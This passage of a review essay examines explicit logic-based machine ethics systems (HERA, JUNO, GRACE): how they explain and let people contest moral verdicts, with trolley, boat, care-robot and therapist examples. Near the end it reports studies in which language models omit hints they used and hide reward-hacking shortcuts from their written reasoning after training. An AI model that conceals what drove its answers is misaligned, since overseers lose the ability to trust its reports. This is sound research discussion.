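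The same group set out the idea in a workshop paper, *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020). In its example, a care robot gets an elderly man called Frank to exercise by falsely telling him that it will be decommissioned if his health declines. A moderator suggests that the robot beg him instead. The system's explanation is that the original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, while the alternative is permissible because begging him is not bad.

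The 2022 paper describes the process in more detail through the example of a conductor who uses a planning system to direct trains. The system follows the do-no-harm principle and proposes letting a train kill five people instead of diverting it towards one.

1. The conductor asks why the system refrained rather than pulling the lever, and chooses the do-no-harm principle for the comparison.
2. The software adds two requirements to the planning problem: the plan must include pulling the lever, and it must satisfy the principle.
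3. The planner searches for such a plan. None exists, because pulling always causes a death, so the software drops the ethical requirement and the planner returns a plan that pulls the lever.
4. The software computes the necessary reason for each verdict. Refraining is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths, and pulling is impermissible because it causes the one death.
5. The software combines the two verdicts and their reasons into a short text.
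6. The conductor can ask again, with a different alternative or a different principle.

In the second step, the software enforces each principle differently. For deontology, it deletes every bad action from the planning problem. For do-no-harm, it tracks the bad facts that the plan's own actions produce and rules out plans that end with any of them. For utilitarianism, it tries possible end states from best to worst until it finds one the planner can reach, which could take a long time because each additional fact doubles the number of states.

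In the paper's example, the conductor asks the question again under utilitarianism. The system answers that pulling is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one, and the conductor decides to pull the lever. But in this second answer, the system still describes refraining as permissible under the do-no-harm principle and doesn't mention that utilitarianism forbids it, so the conductor compares the two plans by different standards.

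People can ask only about the actions in a plan and their order. The conductor cannot ask why pulling the lever has a value of 0, so such a dialogue lets people challenge only part of a verdict.

### What people learned from the explanations

In 2019 Lindner and Möllney announced that a user study was under way on which kinds of reason best communicate which aspects of a situation. The results seem never to have appeared. Neither Lindner's own publication list nor Ulm University's, which runs to 2022, has a title that reports them. The closest is the experiment in the 2022 paper, which compares contrastive explanations with non-contrastive ones.

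Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245 after excluding anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Participants read about the trolley problem with five people on the main track and one on the side track. They then read a robot's judgment on pulling the lever, with an explanation based on one of three principles.

| Principle | Verdict on pulling | Reason given |
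|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible | Pulling a lever is not inherently bad |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Saving five lives is better than saving one |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | Pulling causes the death of the one person |

Three of the six groups read only this. The other three read a contrastive version, which added the verdict on refraining and the reason for it. Everyone then read about the bridge case, in which a man can stop the trolley only by pushing another man onto the track. They rated, on a five-point scale, how likely the robot was to reach each of four judgments: that pushing is ethical, that refraining is ethical, that both are, or that neither is.

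The predictions depended strongly on the principle behind the explanation (F(6,944) = 33.45, p < 0.0001). Compared with the utilitarian groups, people who had read a deontological or do-no-harm explanation thought the robot less likely to approve of pushing and more likely to approve of refraining. This was true of both contrastive and non-contrastive explanations.

The best evidence that people understood something of the principle is the difference between the non-contrastive deontological and utilitarian groups. Both had read that pulling the lever was permissible, and only the reason differed, so the difference cannot be explained by people carrying the verdict over from one case to the other. Carrying the verdict over could explain the do-no-harm result, because those participants had read that pulling was impermissible, and no group saw a verdict without a reason. The comparison also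 partly answers the worry about listeners who do not know the principle, because participants could extend it to a new case although nobody had stated it to them.

However, the participants had to rely partly on their own moral views. According to the deontological explanation, pulling a lever is not inherently bad, but nothing in it implies that pushing a man off a bridge is inherently bad. Krarup and colleagues assume that deontology forbids the push. But Möllney's model of the bridge case assigns pushing no negative value, so HERA's deontological principle permits it. The participants predicted what a textbook deontologist would think, which is not always what the software would compute.

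The six group sizes in the paper add up to 242, not 245. The figure of 944 in the test result is what you get if you treat the four ratings from each of those 242 people as independent. They probably aren't, since someone who expects the robot to approve of pushing is unlikely to expect it to approve only of refraining. An effect this large is unlikely to disappear in a better analysis, but the exact p-values are less reliable.

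In 2020 Krarup and colleagues assumed that contrastive explanations would be useful for understanding the ethics of plans, but the later experiment found no significant advantage for them. The difference came closest to significance in the do-no-harm groups, where readers of the contrastive version were somewhat more likely to predict that the robot would approve of refraining (p = 0.065). Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may supply the contrast themselves, or that the shorter explanations already contained enough information.

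The participants read fixed texts and asked no questions, so the experiment did not test the dialogue that the rest of the paper describes. It also did not compare sufficient, necessary and INUS reasons. Krarup and colleagues add that principles with several conditions, such as double effect, may need an explanation of the principle itself.

How a robot delivers its answer can also matter. In Stellmach and Lindner's footbridge experiment, the robot Immanuel gave the same reason for pushing the man, to save the five, whether it was hesitant or confident. People new to trolley problems blamed it more when it hesitated. Hesitation made little difference to how people judged the act itself, with 73% thinking pushing was wrong after watching the confident robot and 77% after watching the hesitant one. The sample was too small to detect a difference of that size, though a further test suggested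 the true difference was below 20 percentage points.

Stellmach and Lindner had expected a hesitant robot to seem more human and therefore to attract more blame, and their second experiment, published in 2019, supported this explanation. Their other explanation was that a pause may suggest the robot has thought the matter over, and people blame deliberate harm more than impulsive harm. In the first experiment, 66 of the 80 people would not have pushed the man themselves, so it remains unclear whether hesitating would also increase the blame for a decision that most people support.

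## Whether written-down principles make moral judgments open to challenge

Someone who understands a robot's reason may still think the judgment is wrong. One attraction of writing ethical principles down in logic is that this person then has something specific to dispute. For HERA, the argument runs as follows:

1. HERA computes the reason from the formula that produced the verdict, so the reason is faithful to the computation.
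2. The reason consists of claims such as "this death is bad" or "pulling causes it". Each goes back to a value, an equation or an intention that somebody entered in the model.
3. If that entry changes, HERA can evaluate the formula again, and anyone can trace why the verdict changes or stays the same.

Lindner and Möllney make the first of these claims and give trust and transparency as the purpose of explanations. Their paper does not mention contestability, which is an affected person's ability to challenge a judgment on identifiable grounds and have it changed. The 2017 HERA paper does not mention it either, nor does *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, a 2021 paper by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, including Lindner.

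A more recent paper by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), describes a "contestability deficit" in systems that combine their goals and moral constraints in one learned policy. The people affected by such a system have no clear point at which to challenge or revise a decision. Jahn and colleagues think explicit reasons provide such a point.

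Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) made a related case in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, in the same year as Lindner and Möllney. They argue that people need grounds for trusting a system, even if it behaves well. Their example is a hospital robot that answers calls from three patients and sometimes has to recharge. The robot can't tell from the calls how urgent they are, so it works with probabilities. For each possible task and each principle that applies to it, the robot constructs an argument, weighted by the probability of the task and the importance of the principle. It adds up the weights in favour of each action, adds the action's expected usefulness for its ordinary goals, and chooses the action with the highest total. The robot stores the arguments, so making a decision also produces an explanation of it.

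A patient could then dispute a probability, a weight or the method of combining them. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must choose between an action with moral weight 18 and usefulness 3 and an action that scores 10 on both. It chooses the first if it adds the figures (21 against 20) and the second if it multiplies them (54 against 100). Baum and colleagues prefer adding but say they have not settled the question. They also leave open how to extract a useful explanation from the stored arguments. HERA addresses that problem for a simpler kind of judgment by giving sufficient and necessary reasons.

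### Disputing a value

Someone who thinks that pulling the lever is simply a way of killing a person knows to change the value assigned to pulling. If that value is negative, the deontological principle forbids pulling, and the reason becomes that pulling is bad. A value of −1 has the same effect as −1,000.

The definitions also show which principles the change affects. In the five-person trolley problem, the principle of double effect now forbids pulling the lever too, because its first condition is that the action itself is not bad. The do-no-harm, utilitarian and Pareto principles evaluate only consequences, so their verdicts stay the same, and an objector would need a different argument to change them.

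### Disputing a cause

Lindner and colleagues describe an overloaded boat that is about to sink. If the crew throws the biggest man into the sea, the other three passengers survive. Otherwise all four drown. The model has three equations:

> c₁ (the boat sinks) := ¬a₁
>
> c₂ (the biggest man dies) := a₁ ∨ c₁
>
> c₃ (the other three die) := c₁

If the crew throws him overboard, a₁ is true. To test whether this caused his death, HERA sets a₁ to false. The boat then sinks and he dies anyway, so under the but-for test the act does not cause his death. Lindner and colleagues report that double effect permits the act. The do-no-harm principle, by its definition, also permits it. The 2019 algorithm would give "throwing him overboard does not cause his death" as an INUS reason, which is short enough for a robot to state alone.

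Few people would accept that reason, and there are two ways to contest it. One is to give the man's death two variables in the model, one for dying because the crew threw him overboard and one for drowning when the boat sinks. Throwing him overboard then causes the first death, so the do-no-harm principle forbids it. With a single variable, the Pareto principle forbids refraining, because throwing the man overboard is better for the other three and no worse for him. With two, refraining spares him one of the deaths, so the principle permits it. Lindner and colleagues used a single variable so that the model would show that he dies either way.

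The other way is to change what counts as causing. *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment* (Muskalla, 2025) uses a definition by Halpern that lets the test hold other facts fixed as they actually were. The boat stays afloat, so one may keep it afloat in the test. The man would then have lived if the crew had not thrown him, so throwing him counts as the cause of his death. Lindner and colleagues mention but do not adopt Halpern's more elaborate definitions. Adopting one would change HERA and could affect its verdicts in every other situation.

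With either change, the principle of double effect would still permit the action that kills the man. His death would now count against the action, but the three lives saved outweigh it. His death is also not a means of saving the others, because it does not appear in the equation for their survival.

### Disputing the principle

Some objections to a verdict cannot succeed by changing the model and have to challenge the principle instead. One example is the objection that double effect should permit refraining in the five-against-one trolley problem. Refraining is permissible according to the text of the 2017 paper, but Möllney found it forbidden. The principle's third condition requires the agent to intend something good, and HERA lets an agent intend only consequences that its action influences. Refraining influences nothing, so no intention that HERA allows in the model can satisfy the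 condition.

The fifth condition, that the total value must be above zero, is also a problem. Möllney calculated −4 for refraining by adding up everything that is true afterwards: one survival at +1 and five deaths at −5. But the definition counts only what the action causes, and since refraining causes nothing, the total should be 0. Both totals fail the condition, but relaxing it to "not below zero" would allow 0 and still rule out −4.

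Relaxing the condition would also permit pulling the lever in the one-against-one case, where the values cancel out. A narrower amendment would apply the third and fifth conditions only to actions that cause something. This would give the verdict in the 2017 text without changing the verdicts on pulling the lever. The amendment's effects are easy to work out, though that doesn't settle whether it is a good moral principle.

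### One verdict with two different reasons

People also need to know the reason for a verdict before they can challenge it. In the lying dilemma from the 2017 paper, a care robot tells Mr Smith that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises. The false belief motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthy. The modeller can assign the value −1 either to the lie or to the false belief.

| What is bad | Deontological principle | Do-no-harm principle | Double effect |
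|---|---|---|---|
| The lie itself | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden: the act is bad (condition 1) |
| The false belief | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden: a bad means to a good end (condition 4) |

Lindner and colleagues give the results for double effect, and the other results follow from the definitions. Someone who compared only the double-effect verdicts would see no difference between the two models.

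Mr Smith might reply that a well-meant lie is not bad in itself. In the first model this is enough, because double effect permits the lie if its value is 0. In the second, the lie already has a value of 0, so he would have to argue instead that his false belief is not bad. If the modeller had assigned −1 to both the lie and the false belief, Mr Smith would have to win both arguments.

Möllney's version of the dilemma leaves out Mr Smith's false belief. In it, the lie leads directly to exercise and is itself bad. No reason computed from this model can include the false belief, so if that is what Mr Smith minds, he has to object to the model.

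### Changing the rules in use

Dennis, Bentzen, Lindner and Fisher studied how to change a machine's values safely while it is in use. They built an agent called JUNO around HERA. Each context, such as "night" or "fire", has a condition and a list of changes to a default model. JUNO checks which conditions hold, applies the corresponding changes, uses HERA to determine which actions are permissible, and then carries one out.

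In a smart-home example from Dennis and colleagues, noisy children go quiet when the system turns on a games console. HERA's Kantian principle forbids using people merely as a means, so the children must also benefit from the system's goal. The system turns on the console if a parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, but not if the parent wants to watch television, because the model assumes that the children benefit only from the wrapping. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is open to argument. A parent who thinks that children benefit from a rested parent could change it in the model, and the system would then turn on the console for television too.

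Such a change could have unwanted effects elsewhere. To catch them, a model checker goes through all possible combinations and sequences of contexts and either proves that a property always holds or returns a counterexample. Dennis and colleagues proved that both the utilitarian and the Kantian version of the agent will eventually try to evacuate the house if they believe there is a fire. If a user's change broke this property, the counterexample would show in which situation. The proof starts from the agent's belief, so it doesn't rule out failures caused by a faulty smoke detector. Their paper reports no trial in which users changed the rules.

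### Four objections

The most obvious objection is that somebody has to build the model by hand, which Lindner and colleagues listed as a limitation. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn (2022) discusses a general form of this difficulty, the frame problem of separating relevant from irrelevant information. She does not think it rules out rule-based systems, because principles can still cover part of morality.

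Lindner and colleagues proposed letting the robot learn some of the values. It considers several models at once and adjusts their probabilities when people praise or sanction something. In their example, the robot does not know whether cakes are good or whether deaths are bad, so it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. After seeing someone praise a cake and someone sanction a death, it gives a probability of 64% to the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad. Its confidence that baking is permissible under utilitarianism rises from 50% to 80%. The robot can learn some values this way, but people still have to write the equations on which the verdict in the boat case depends.

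A second difficulty is that a reason can accurately describe the computation and still be wrong about the world. HERA would correctly report that, in its model, throwing the man overboard did not cause his death. An explicit reason at least gives people a claim to check, but Misselhorn asks whether human operators can rationally doubt a system's decision without independent information. Explicit reasons are also little help with omissions, such as the false belief missing from Möllney's model.

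People may struggle to challenge a principle written in logic if they can't read the logic. Dennis and colleagues found that users could not easily specify the goals of each action, as HERA's Kantian principle requires, so they had the software infer the goals from the system's overall goals and the causal equations. This saves users work, but they no longer write one of the premises themselves. Plain sentences may help more. In the experiment by Krarup and colleagues, participants applied a robot's reason to a new case without seeing a formula, though the experiment did not ask them to find a mistaken premise.

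Finally, knowing the reason for a judgment does not give anyone a right to appeal it. Mr Smith may know exactly which number he rejects and have nobody to tell. A law or the organisation running the robot would have to provide someone who can hear objections and change the model. HERA would help that person by showing what a change does, but it cannot settle whose objections count. Dennis and colleagues ask in their ethics statement whose values a system captures, whom its designers fail to consult and when society's values should override an individual's. They say that their technical work does not solve these problems.

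### Comparison with language models

A language model can discuss a moral dilemma without anyone building a causal model, and its explanations are usually easier to read than HERA's. But the reasons it states may not be the ones that determined its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by putting hints in questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average. DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

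Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who disputes a language model's stated reason may be disputing something that had no influence on the decision. Baum and colleagues warned in 2019 that arguments reconstructed afterwards for a learned system might be mere rationalisations. HERA avoids this risk because its verdict and reason come from the same formula.

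That advantage would shrink if a language model wrote the causal agency model. HERA's reasons would still be faithful to the formula, but the language model's explanation for its choice of values and equations might be unreliable. People could still inspect and correct those values and equations, which they can't do with the language model's inner workings.

### Adding explicit reasons to learned systems

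Jahn and colleagues propose GRACE, a system that leaves a learned system to pursue its goal but adds a moral module and a guard. The moral module uses explicit reasons to determine which types of action are permissible, and the guard tries to block all others. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier version for reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards.

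Jahn and colleagues use an AI therapist as their example in the GRACE paper, though they stress that they do not endorse hasty use of AI in therapy. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The module has a rule that protects private data, including the patient's location, so the therapist does nothing. A "moral advisor", who could be a user, a supervisor or an expert committee, responds that the therapist should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds this as a rule and ranks it above privacy, so the correction also applies to later cases.

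Unlike HERA, GRACE includes a way to submit objections. But the advisor has the final say, and the design doesn't guarantee that the patient can reach the advisor.

The explicit reasons can also fail to settle the decision. In the next version of the example, the patient asks the therapist not to intervene. One rule favours following the patient's wishes and another favours reporting the danger. The module does not rank these rules, so it permits both actions and the learned system chooses. This is the hardest decision in the example, and anyone who wanted to challenge it would again face an opaque system.

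The claim that GRACE makes decisions contestable is so far based on its design. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models. They have yet to evaluate the full architecture, including how much the moral constraints reduce performance, how reliably the system behaves in new situations, and how well it uses advice from real human overseers. They also plan to study the quality of its justifications.

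Muskalla wants to reduce the number of rules people have to write by deriving some automatically. Suppose a system's only rule is to rescue villagers when a flood endangers them. A weakness in a dam is then already a reason to reinforce the dam if the weakness would cause the danger, reinforcing the dam would prevent it, and the rescue is meant to end it.

The last condition blocks some bad inferences. A self-driving car should slow down when children are nearby, but the purpose of slowing down is not to make the children leave, so it doesn't follow that the car should stop children from coming near. Anyone who objects to a derived rule can dispute either the original rule or the causal claims that link it to the derived one.

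Muskalla illustrates the method with the dam and reports no experiment. The method so far covers only deterministic models and requires the causal model to be correct. A slip in the model can easily change the result, as one in the paper shows. In the text, the dam bursts if it is weak *and* certain other factors are present, but the formal listing has the equivalent of *or*. With "or", the other factors would be enough to burst even a sound dam. Whenever they were present, the weakness would not count as a cause, and the system would no longer derive the rule to reinforce the dam.
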